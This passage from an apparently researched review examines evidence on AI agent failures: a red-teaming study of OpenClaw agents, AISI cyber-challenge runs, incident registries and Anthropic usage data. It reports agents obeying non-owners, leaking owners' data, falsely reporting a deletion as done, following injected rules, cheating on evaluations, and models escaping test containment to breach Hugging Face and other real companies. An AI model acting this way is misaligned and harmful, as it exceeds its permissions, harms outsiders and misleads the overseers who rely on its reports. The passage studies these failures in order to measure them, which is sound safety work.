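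Mastouri and colleagues then examined 433 open-source agent systems. Of the 265 that have to keep information between requests, 99 (37.4 per cent) would lose it in a restart. Because these findings came from reading code, they also restarted, stopped or otherwise disturbed 12 of the systems. Of the 16 failures they had predicted, 14 occurred. In seven cases where they had predicted no failure, there was none. This is good evidence that their reading of the code was mostly right.

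The study's percentages are calculated over systems. Estimating how many conversations users lose would also require knowing how often the systems restart and how many people use them. A percentage can also be based on few cases. According to the abstract, every deployment the researchers could assess cuts off running work when it stops, but that covers only eight of the 27 systems to which the obligation applied. The code of the other 19 did not settle the question.

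Mastouri and colleagues rated severity more carefully than many researchers do. They fixed their criteria in advance, classified the 14 obligations independently and agreed on all of them, which shows that the criteria are clear. But the ratings are still judgements about how bad a failure would be, and no data on what users lost supports them.

### Agents of Chaos

Red-teamers can follow up whatever looks promising, whereas test suites cover only situations that somebody has written down in advance. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave twenty AI researchers two weeks in February 2026 to interact with six agents and try to break them.

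The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, long-term memory and messaging services. Each agent could run any command on its own virtual machine and edit the files that contained its own instructions. Each used email and Discord, a chat service. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and shared one Discord server. Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and shared a second server. Every agent had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions. The researchers call everyone else a non-owner.

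The agents first had to send greetings to members of the lab, knowing only their names. After that the participants could try whatever they liked. The paper presents eleven cases in detail.

| Case | Agents | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ash | Disabled its own email client to protect a non-owner's secret |
| 2 | Ash, Doug, Mira | Carried out most requests from non-owners, one of which yielded 124 email records |
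| 3 | Jarvis | Disclosed its owner's bank account and Social Security numbers to a non-owner |
| 4 | Ash, Flux | Kept replying to each other and left background processes running |
| 5 | Doug, Mira | Stored ever more data for a non-owner without telling the owner; large emails overloaded the mail server |
| 6 | Quinn | Broke off with an "unknown error" when answering on politically sensitive topics |
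| 7 | Ash | Made larger and larger concessions to a researcher whose name it had published |
| 8 | Ash | Took a non-owner for its owner and deleted its own files |
| 9 | Doug, Mira | Worked out together how to download research papers |
| 10 | Ash | Followed harmful rules from a document that a non-owner could edit |
| 11 | Ash | Sent a defamatory message to its email contacts |

Case 9 is an example of cooperation and involves no failure. Case 11 took place after the two weeks had ended.

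In case 1, a researcher who did not own Ash told it a fictional password and asked it to keep this secret. When she later wanted the email deleted, Ash had no tool for deleting single emails. It eventually offered to reset its whole email setup, which it called a "nuclear" option, and asked her twice to confirm. It then did the reset and reported that the secret was gone, but the owner found the message still in the mailbox at the email provider. Ash could no longer use its email, and the owner had to reinstall the software.

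In this one case, a non-owner got an agent to disable something its owner relied on, and the agent's report of what it had done was false. The false report is arguably more worrying for researchers studying agents, because a deployment record that relied on Ash's own account would have recorded a successful deletion. The damage was modest. Only the local software was gone and the mailbox was intact, although the paper at one point describes Ash as having deleted the owner's entire mail server.

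In Case 2, agents mostly followed instructions from people who had no authority over them, as long as the requests did not look harmful. An agent named Ash gave one researcher a file listing the senders and subject lines of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine that were also unrelated to him. Another agent, Doug, treated the same researcher's request for a meeting with its owner as suspicious and declined it. But it revealed the owner's private email address while declining, so a simple count of refusals would have recorded this failure as a success.

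In case 3, the researchers invented an owner for Jarvis and planted his bank account number, Social Security number and medical details in his email. Jarvis refused when a non-owner asked for the Social Security number, but when asked for the email that contained it, Jarvis supplied everything unredacted. Jarvis would have passed a test that used only the direct question. The case shows that a refusal can depend on how a request is worded, so a refusal is weak evidence that the information is safe.

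The data in case 3 were fictional, so the leak harmed nobody. Other parts of the study had small but real consequences. Ash's owner lost time on repairs, Ash published the names of six researchers without their consent, and people in the lab received an alarming, false message about a made-up person.

The paper also describes five attempts that did not go as the researchers expected. One agent refused to pass a malicious message on to other agents, and refused related requests in more than 14 variations. Ash would not forge the sender of an email. Jarvis would not alter stored emails directly, although it was technically able to. Doug and Mira both rejected a message from someone who claimed to be their real owner and to have lost control of his accounts. They were right, but they checked by asking the account that the sender said an impostor had taken over.

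The fifth of these cases had a mixed result. A researcher asked Doug and Mira separately to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. Doug later warned Mira about the researcher, and Mira said it would refuse such requests in future. In a revised version on the web, Shapira and colleagues add that they found no lasting entry about this in Mira's memory files. It is therefore unclear whether the new policy would have lasted beyond the conversation.

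### Existence and frequency

Shapira and colleagues argue that it takes a great deal of evidence to demonstrate robustness but only one counterexample to demonstrate a vulnerability. They write that their goal "was not to statistically estimate failure rates", so their eleven cases and five failed attempts do not amount to a success rate of 11 in 16. They also say that they did not document every failed attempt. Several people tried to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded, and the researchers count this as one case.

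These results don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. The paper states that agents complied with "most" requests from non-owners in case 2, but it doesn't give the number of requests. The participants had also volunteered to find weaknesses, which was the right way to find them but made the mix of requests quite unlike what an agent would meet at work.

The study also cannot show which model is safer. Eight of the eleven cases involve only Kimi agents and two involve only Claude agents, but there were twice as many Kimi agents, and they had different owners and a different server. Any of these could explain the difference. One agent, Ash, appears in seven of the eleven cases, perhaps because it was unusually easy to manipulate, or perhaps because people most liked to talk to it. To isolate the effect of the model, the researchers would have had to run both models on both servers,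 under the same owners.

Shapira and colleagues call the agents autonomous, but humans initiated most of what the agents did. OpenClaw can start tasks on a schedule, but this function often failed during the first part of the study, until an upgrade on 10 February fixed the errors. Even then, according to the paper, the agents rarely scheduled anything unless their owner told them to. The cases are therefore much better evidence about how agents respond to people than about what they do when left alone.

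None of these objections weakens the claim that the failures can happen. Ash disabled its email client, and a log of ten thousand other requests that it handled perfectly wouldn't change that. It also doesn't matter here that the effects of the model and the server can't be separated, since something in that combination was enough to produce the failure.

The setup matters more, because a claim that something can happen depends on the conditions. The abstract refers to "realistic deployment settings", but in the revised version Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations. These emphasise that its agents are not meant for several users and that untrusted people should have no direct access to channels such as Discord. Shapira and colleagues now describe their setup as "a homebrewed multi-agent & multi-user system". A defender of OpenClaw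 could say that the study shows what happens when people ignore the security recommendations.

That description fits part of the study but is not a reason to dismiss the study. People do ignore manuals, and closing Discord to strangers would not have stopped anyone from writing to an agent with an email address. Red-teaming cannot show how many owners run agents like this.

The revision also corrected a fact in case 4. In the first version, Ash and Flux replied to each other for at least nine days, until their owner stepped in. In the revised version, they stopped on their own after about an hour. The case still shows that two agents can get into a pointless and wasteful conversation, but a loop that runs for nine days until a human steps in is much more serious than one the agents end themselves within about an hour. A single counterexample can prove that a failure is possible and still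 be badly wrong about how severe it is.

Shapira and colleagues published the full logs of the Discord conversations, so somebody could count how many requests non-owners made there and how many the agents granted. The result would be hard to interpret, because the participants learned from each refusal and tried something else. Counting the attempts before the first success for each type of attack might be more useful, because it would give some idea of how much effort an attacker needs. That matters more to an owner than the proportion of a red-teamer's messages that worked.

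### A search that counted its runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, has produced the kind of figures that *Agents of Chaos* lacks. In July 2026 it gave agents cybersecurity challenges in 122 runs across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no evidence that they had caused real-world harm.

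AISI was measuring how well the models could solve the challenges, and learned of the unsanctioned actions only when its security team noticed unusual data transfers. Because it had a record of every run, its staff could review them all, using automated scans and expert reading, and count the runs in which no such actions occurred. The published figures can be broken down into Mythos 5 (Anthropic), GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) and the other five models. The number of Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions and the figures for the other five models are calculated by subtraction.

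| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The overall figure of 8 per cent depends on how often AISI happened to use each model. The rates for individual models are more informative, but they are based on few runs. For Mythos 5, a 95 per cent confidence interval is about 10 to 36 per cent.

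Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes the runs were independent. Some agents left material online that later agents found and used, so one unsanctioned action could make others more likely. AISI also reports that the 19 actions came mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one agent. The number of runs is therefore a better basis for a rate than the number of actions, though neither is ideal.

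The rates were also measured under unusual conditions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters developers normally use to block dangerous requests. Nobody had told the agents to stay away from outsiders. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task, which may well have encouraged it to do so. Faulty instructions cannot be the whole explanation, since agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. A breakdown of the 122 runs by whether the instructions were faulty would help. AISI warns that it saw few events, under very specific conditions, and cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

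The same caution applies to the results for the five models that took no unsanctioned actions. If AISI divided the 44 runs equally among them, each model had about nine. A model that took unsanctioned actions in a quarter of its runs would still have about an 8 per cent chance of taking none in nine runs.

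## Registries of publicly disclosed incidents

Outside a test like AISI's, people usually learn that an agent has failed only if someone involved publishes an account. The Agent Incident Registry (AIR), which Kumar and colleagues described in September 2026, collects such accounts and is specific to agents. It has 487 records of events that became public from 2022 onwards.

The website for Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (AIR, 2026) compares the registry to the CVE list of software flaws. Like CVE entries, AIR records have permanent numbers, so people discussing an event can make sure they mean the same one. The Replit deletion, for example, is AIR-2025-0061.

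### Building the registry

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories, vendors' disclosures, academic papers, press reports and court records, and found 602 candidates. They compared identifiers, sources, quotations, dates and titles to find candidates that described the same event, and a curator checked each proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left the 487 records.

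The number of duplicates is not a reliable guide to how many events the search missed, because sources on AI failures copy from each other. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. If few do, the lake must hold many fish that they haven't caught. The simplest version of this method assumes that the two catches are independent. But a newspaper story often becomes a database entry, so newspapers and databases would overlap heavily even if most events never reached either. As Kumar and colleagues point out, one cannot tell from their duplicates how many events nobody disclosed.

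A record must involve something specific to agents, such as tool use, document retrieval or delegated authority. This excludes deepfakes and prompts that merely get a chatbot to produce forbidden text. Each record also needs a source that the team could retrieve and a verbatim quotation that supports the event. The team excluded 52 leads without such a source from all its statistics. A quotation proves only that somebody made a claim, which may be wrong, and 30 of the records rely on second-hand reports. Records also count equally despite great differences in scale, so a malware campaign with thousands of victims would count the same as a single lost folder.

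One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second person then checked all 487 records. Kumar and colleagues report no agreement statistic because the second person could see the existing labels. That was the right choice, since people tend to accept a label they are shown, but it leaves readers without a measure of the labels' reliability. Shah and colleagues' annotators at first agreed poorly on what counted as agent software, and some of AIR's labels look at least as hard to assign. The AIR team marked 113 records as debatable on what part the AI system played.

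The sources leave many other questions unanswered. They don't show whether a safeguard held in 390 of the 487 cases, or what level of access to tools the agent had in any of the 487. A likely reason, given in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, is that incident reporting relies largely on public data, which leave out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning and browser history. AIR can therefore help researchers find cases of a failure, but it seldom contains enough information to explain them.

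Enkrypt AI, which runs the registry, sells AI security products. The software company Anaconda (2026) announced on 4 August that it had bought the firm. Kumar and his co-authors work for Anaconda and declare a conflict of interest. They are also using the registry to supply scenarios for red-teaming, a service such a company can sell. A security vendor might well gain from a list that makes agents look dangerous, but the paper's repeated warnings not to treat its counts as measures of risk mostly work against that interest. The website is less careful, suggesting that researchers can use the data to "measure trends", whereas the paper attributes changes over time to changes in what people disclose. The team plans a corrections process independent of its employer, but this was not running when the team froze the data on 5 September.

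### What the 24 per cent measures

Each record has one label for how the event became public and another for realized harm. "In the wild" covers observed attacks and attempted attacks. "Safety failure" covers events with no attacker. "Responsible disclosure" covers weaknesses in products that researchers or vendors reported, and "research demonstration" covers failures that researchers caused deliberately to show they were possible.

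| Disclosure class | Records | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All | 487 | 184 | 38% |

An incident's class is almost enough to tell whether there was harm. Researchers who report a flaw before anyone exploits it have no harm to describe, while accidents without an attacker seldom become public unless somebody lost something. If a coding agent starts to delete a database and the user stops it in time, the user may see no reason to post about it.

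Kumar and colleagues base their main figure on the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. They exclude robots and vehicles without generative AI, attacks on AI systems, and cases in which a person acted on an AI system's output. Realized harm occurred in 81 of the 336 records, or 24 per cent. A reader could easily take this to mean that about a quarter of agent failures harm someone.

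The figure is an average of two very different groups. Disclosures and demonstrations make up 242 of the 336 records, and 3 of these (1.2 per cent) involved harm. The other 94 are attacks in the wild and safety failures, and 78 of them (83 per cent) did:

(94 × 83% + 242 × 1.2%) / 336 ≈ 24%

If researchers published another 242 flaws next year, again with harm in 3 of them, the share of entries with harm would fall to 84 out of 578, or about 15 per cent, even though agents had become no safer. The share would rise if researchers published no flaws for a year.

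A few prolific publishers have a similar effect. Embrace The Red, an independent security research site, was the first source for 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved harm. Without those 75, the share of records involving harm rises from 24 to 31 per cent. The ten largest sources together account for 170 records, 14 of which involved harm. Without all ten, the share is 40 per cent (67 of 166). That figure is no closer to the true risk than 24 per cent is, but the difference shows how much the result depends on who happened to publish.

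Treating the records as independent gives a confidence interval of 20 to 29 per cent. When Kumar and colleagues instead resampled whole sources, as one would resample users who each contribute many sessions, the interval widened to between 15 and 38 per cent. Even the wider interval covers only uncertainty within this collection and does not account for failures that never reached it.

### Autonomy and harm

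AIR also labels how independently the system acted. Copilot in the EchoLeak attack was an assistant. Approval-gated systems, the next level up, ask a person to confirm important actions. The Replit agent was semi-autonomous because it ran several commands without approval, but within a task that a user had given it. A bot that picked and published social media posts on its own was fully autonomous.

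The share of records with realized harm rises from 8 per cent for assistants to 54 per cent for fully autonomous systems. Readers who see only these figures will probably conclude that autonomy makes agents several times as dangerous. The table breaks the figures down, grouping attacks in the wild and safety failures as "field events".

| Autonomy | Records | Field events | Harm, all records | Harm, field events | Harm, disclosures and demonstrations |
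|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Approval-gated | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 (31%) | 40 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 (56%) | 32 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

The share of records with harm closely follows the share that are field events. Most field events at every level of autonomy involved harm, but hardly any disclosures or demonstrations did. The records on assistants rarely mention a victim because they are mainly researchers' reports of flaws such as EchoLeak. Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if every level had the same mix of disclosure classes, and got 42, 41, 34 and 45 per cent, with no steady rise. They caution that some of the groups behind these figures contain only one or two records.

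This doesn't show that autonomy is harmless. If autonomous agents do cause more accidents, those accidents will enter the registry as field events, and a comparison within each class will remove the real effect along with the distortion. There are only two field events for approval-gated systems. The approval step may stop most failures, few people may use such systems, or people may not write about failures that a human caught. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know how many runs there were at each level of autonomy.

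### Checking a test suite against the registry

Kumar and colleagues propose that the registry is better used to look for kinds of failure that a test suite leaves out. Their example is InjecAgent, a suite of 1,054 injected instructions by Zhan and colleagues. Its cases combine 17 tools that a user might ask an agent to use with 62 attacker goals. In every case, the attacker's instruction is in the tool's output.

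AIR divides systems into twelve "surfaces", such as coding agents, browser agents, memory stores and multi-agent systems. To place InjecAgent's cases among them, Kumar and colleagues assigned each user tool to the kind of product that would have it. This put 434 cases under enterprise assistants, 434 under browser agents, 186 under coding agents and none under the other nine surfaces.

The three-out-of-twelve figure partly reflects how the team drew its categories. One of the twelve is "other", and the software that InjecAgent runs on would literally count as an "agent framework", which the team chose to leave out. The audit's other result is firmer. An attacker triggers all 1,054 InjecAgent cases, while AIR contains 92 safety failures with no attacker.

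Even the 92 needs adjusting, because its breakdown implies that 44 of these failures involved systems without generative AI, which a test for language-model agents could not be expected to cover. A fairer comparison uses the 38 in which a generative system acted, 34 of them with realized harm, but the gap remains. The documented failures without an attacker include destructive commands and material that an agent published without being asked. An agent could resist every injection in InjecAgent and still delete a live database during a freeze. To test for that, a tester would have to vary the workload, the state of the system or the agent's permissions, with no malicious text. For example, they could ask the agent to repair a failing job when the quickest repair would break the freeze.

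InjecAgent was designed to study prompt injection, so none of this makes it a bad test. None of this shows what other suites omit, either. Results from more than one suite would give a reader a better idea of how safe an agent is.

The audit also can't show how common failures without an attacker are. They make up 19 per cent of AIR's records, but 55 per cent (188 of 344) of those in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), published through Cyera, another security vendor. Halamish and Tokarev started from 7,246 public reports and kept the incidents they considered relevant to businesses. Most of the difference seems to come from what each team included. Without AIR's disclosures and demonstrations, failures without an attacker make up 46 per cent of its remaining records (92 of 202). Because these percentages describe collections, test designers shouldn't divide a suite in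 proportion to them. One well-documented case can be enough reason to add a test if the failure is serious.

### How other collections choose their incidents

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, keeps a much smaller list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own evaluations, where its staff had found more than 100 solutions they judged to be cheating and, after a quick review, chose the ones that seemed most interesting. Another 24 come from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously.

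Of the public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which are reports on the testing of its new models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. None come from Google or Meta. METR could only include incidents that a company had described in enough detail, so the counts don't show how often each company's agents misbehave, and ranking companies by them would penalise the one that published the most.

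The agent did not take effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs in any of the 44 cases, so METR infers that routine monitoring could have caught them all. That is true of these cases, but an incident in which the agent erased the evidence well would have been much less likely to reach the list. METR acknowledges that there may be far more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. METR sorts the incidents into broad tiers of severity, and Claude Opus 4.7 then sets the exact score within each tier, including for seven incidents that involve Claude Opus 4.7 itself.

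METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" took deceptive or overreaching actions. Forty-four selected cases cannot show that such actions are routine, but METR's evaluations could if METR compared the number of runs with cheating to the number without.

The AI Incident Database covers all kinds of AI, and human editors decide what goes in. It added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, 36 per cent more than the 109 it added in the previous three months. This increase does not necessarily show a trend, because the additions partly reflect what the editors happened to research, as one of them, Atherton (2026), explains in *AI Incident Roundup*. After seeing reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched the country's local news and worked backwards in time. Judging by their titles, about 15 of the 148 incidents came from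 Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. A country's count therefore depends partly on whether an editor chose to search its news.

Incidents can also enter the database years after they happen. One of the summer additions concerns an earthquake alert system in February 2023. Changes in the categories also make editions harder to compare. Atherton's earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) noted an uptick in agent failures and listed seven, with five cybersecurity cases in a separate group. The summer edition combines agents and cybersecurity into one group of 11 incidents, compared with 12 across the two earlier groups.

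His searches do find local incidents that English-language searches would probably miss, and each one is useful for learning what can happen. The database is less useful for studying agents, since most of its incidents don't involve them. In MIT's incident tracker, which uses a language model to label the same records, the most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos. The tracker classes only 2 per cent of the incidents as occurring before deployment.

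The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has automated the whole process of cataloguing incidents. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models then classify the event as an "incident", which caused harm, or a "hazard", which could plausibly have caused it. The models first classify a summary of the event and then the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label among the articles. The monitor listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards by mid-September 2026.

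This is 35 times the size of AIR, but the monitor can only find what news outlets cover. It may also count a long-running story more than once, because it adds articles to an event for at most four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event.

Agreement between these collections is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on each other's reports. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies, deleted the production database and its backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* records a 30-hour outage. The AI Incident Database also lists the case. Halamish and Tokarev, who open their analysis with it, took their reports from that database and the OECD's monitor, among other sources, so the three entries are not independent confirmations.

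### A test with real victims

Most tests of agents harm nobody, but an event in July 2026 was both a test and a real incident. OpenAI was running internal evaluations of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that they also broke into four accounts on four publicly available services.

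The runs were meant to test the models, but Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part and had to deal with a real intrusion. AIR's separate labels allow for this, since a demonstration can also have realized harm. One of AIR's records is a research demonstration in which an attacker's code ran on the machines of 16 people who hadn't consented. The disclosure class is still hard to choose. The attack could be a "research demonstration" because it came out of a controlled test, or a "safety failure" because nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face.

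Kumar and colleagues list all five records that they code as both realized harm and a disclosure or demonstration, and this event isn't one of them. If they count it as realized harm, they must have filed it under another class. That would be defensible, but it would affect the pattern described earlier. If tests that hurt outsiders are classed as "safety failures", research demonstrations rarely hurt anyone partly by definition.

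The OECD's monitor has at least three records of the event, and their labels conflict. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, is labelled an incident. Its explanation, written by a language model, classes the harm as disruption of critical infrastructure, and according to its summary no customer data was stolen. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), from a week later, is also labelled an incident, but its summary includes data exfiltration. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), dated 31 July, covers the breach together with other escapes. It is labelled a hazard with "no indication of realized harm", although its summary mentions breaches at two companies. Someone counting the monitor's incidents would therefore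 count this event twice, and a search for hazards would return it again.

The AI Incident Database covers OpenAI's incident in a single record, *Incident 1604* (2026), which has 12 reports attached and names both Hugging Face and OpenAI as harmed parties. The editors made separate records for similar incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. In Incident 1627, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched that of a fictional target, and it continued after recognising that the target was probably real. In Incident 1629, an internal Claude model scanned about 9,000 internet targets and broke into a real company's application, but stopped once it recognised that the host was real. These behaviours differed enough to justify two records. However, a count by developer would give Anthropic at least two incidents and OpenAI one, even though OpenAI's incident involved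 a major platform and four further accounts.

The event also shows that whether an agent failure is recorded can depend on the victim. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It knew then that an AI agent was responsible but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI identified the model on 21 July. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or taken the intruder for a human, the registries might have had no record of an agent failure, at least until OpenAI found it independently.

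Because this was a test, OpenAI could in principle calculate what share of its evaluation runs led to an intrusion. That rate would help anyone planning similar tests, but a customer couldn't use it to estimate how likely an agent with its normal safeguards is to break into another company during routine work such as answering email.

### What developers must report

Registries mostly depend on people choosing to publish, but the law now requires developers to report a few kinds of incident. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

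California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

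Most of AIR's records would fall well below these thresholds. EchoLeak had no known victims, and the Replit deletion injured nobody. It is arguable whether the attack on Hugging Face would qualify under either law, since it caused no injury and the damage to property is hard to assess.

Reports under these laws also go to officials rather than to the public. California exempts them from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Officials may therefore come to hold a fairly complete list of the most serious events, though it will omit any that developers did not notice. The compilers of public registries cannot see this list. The official count is likely to rise once reporting becomes mandatory, even if agents fail no more often than before.

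## Usage data from large deployments

Registries leave out runs in which nothing went wrong, but the companies that supply the models have records of them. When an agent uses a model hosted by the model's developer, every request to use a tool passes through that developer's servers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is one of the most detailed public accounts of such records and covers late 2025 and early 2026.

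Anthropic used two sources. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which other companies build its Claude models into their products. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which calls belong to the same session. It can see the conversation that led to a call but not what happened afterwards.

The second source was Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The company can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but the data cover only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software engineering.

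### How a model scored the calls

Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying data for privacy reasons, so Claude classified the calls. For each call, Claude received the agent's instructions and the conversation so far, and scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means that an error would have no consequences, and 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means that the agent appeared to follow explicit human instructions, and a high score means that it operated independently. Anthropic did not define the levels in between and relied on Claude's general judgement, so it treats the scores as useful mainly for comparing actions. An action with a risk score of 6 should be riskier than one with a score of 3, but not necessarily twice as risky.

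Anthropic then grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged the scores within each. These are some of the clusters with high average risk or autonomy:

| Cluster | Mean risk | Mean autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building backdoors that leak API keys, disguised as ordinary features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving metallic sodium and reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
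| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checking the health of computer systems | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The scores depend heavily on the model's judgement. For example, the score of 2.2 for trading cryptocurrency may be fair if the sums were small or the trades were simulated, but Anthropic cannot tell whether anyone executed the trades.

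Averages can also hide the dangerous cases. If 990 bug-fix deployments each had a risk score of 3 and another ten each had a score of 9, the cluster's mean would be 3.06. Anthropic also left out clusters with too few calls or customers, so the most unusual uses of agents do not appear.

### What Anthropic found

About 80 per cent of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human seemed to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of calls. Apparently irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, made up only 0.8 per cent of the sample, or about 8,000 actions. Because this label is so rare, a substantial share of those 8,000 could be false alarms.

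Anthropic considers its figures for human involvement to be upper bounds because, in its manual validation, Claude sometimes reported a human where there was none but was nearly always right when it found no human involved. A customer's staff may also review the agent's work later, which Anthropic cannot see, so the 73 per cent is an upper bound only on the involvement visible at the time of the call. Human involvement was less common in harder work, at 67 per cent of calls for highly complex tasks compared with 87 per cent for the simplest ones.

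Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so the increase affected a very small share of turns.

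After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. If so, a change in the users can change the length of these turns even if the agent stays the same.

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half of the time, tasks that take a human nearly five hours. Anthropic gives about 42 minutes for the 99.9th percentile of turns in this comparison. METR's figure is the time a human would need, while Anthropic's is the time the agent ran, so the gap doesn't show that the longest turns use only a seventh of what the model can do. An agent that completed a job that takes a human five hours in 20 minutes would be consistent with both figures. METR's tests also have no users who interrupt and no real consequences.

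Anthropic points out these differences but still concludes that the two measurements together suggest models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The comparison adds little support for this conclusion, though it may well be true. Usage data from Anthropic's own staff is better evidence. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This evidence is still limited, because Claude judged which tasks had succeeded and employees of the company that makes the tool are unusual users.

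### Denominators without numerators

These figures measure exposure (how often agents take actions that could go wrong) and oversight (how often somebody appears to be in a position to stop them), but not how often agents fail. If all 8,000 irreversible actions had been emails to customers, a researcher would still need to know how many went to the wrong customer to calculate a failure rate. The figures are still useful for other purposes, such as estimating that a rule about irreversible actions would apply to about one in 125 calls.

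Interruptions are an unreliable measure of failures. Users made 32 per cent of their interruptions of Claude Code to supply missing context or corrections, and 17 per cent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. They made another 7 per cent because they had already received enough help to continue without it, so a count of interruptions would include some sessions that went well. It would also miss every failure that happened while nobody was watching.

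Anthropic believes that many of the highest-risk clusters consist of security evaluations in which, for instance, someone deliberately asked an agent to steal data. It cannot separate these evaluations from real use, and removing them might lower the measured risk considerably.

Sampling individual calls also gives more weight to agents that make many calls per task. Suppose a coding agent makes 300 calls per task, all reversible, and an agent that issues refunds makes three, the last of which is irreversible. If each completes 1,000 tasks, only 0.3 per cent of all calls will be irreversible, but half of the tasks will include one. Anthropic's figure of 0.8 per cent of calls could therefore correspond to a much higher share of tasks. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls in the sample, but probably for a smaller share of the tasks.

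The study covers only agents that use Anthropic's models. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools built for a common standard called MCP, does not depend on a single model provider. It reports that tools for taking actions, as opposed to perceiving or reasoning, rose from 27 per cent of tool use in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. But it measures use by downloads, and a downloaded tool may never have been called.

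Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analysed a June 2026 sample of usage data from GitHub Copilot, another coding agent. The sample covered 3.2 million users, 13 million sessions and 761 million calls to language models, or about 58 calls per session. The researchers aimed to help engineers run such agents efficiently, so the data describe the workload, not failures.

Anthropic was reporting on its own product. In its post, it advises policymakers against requiring human approval for every action, a rule that would make Claude Code less convenient. Anthropic is frank about the limits of its data, but outsiders cannot check the classifications against the original calls, and its staff can do so only where privacy permits.

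### What human approval is worth

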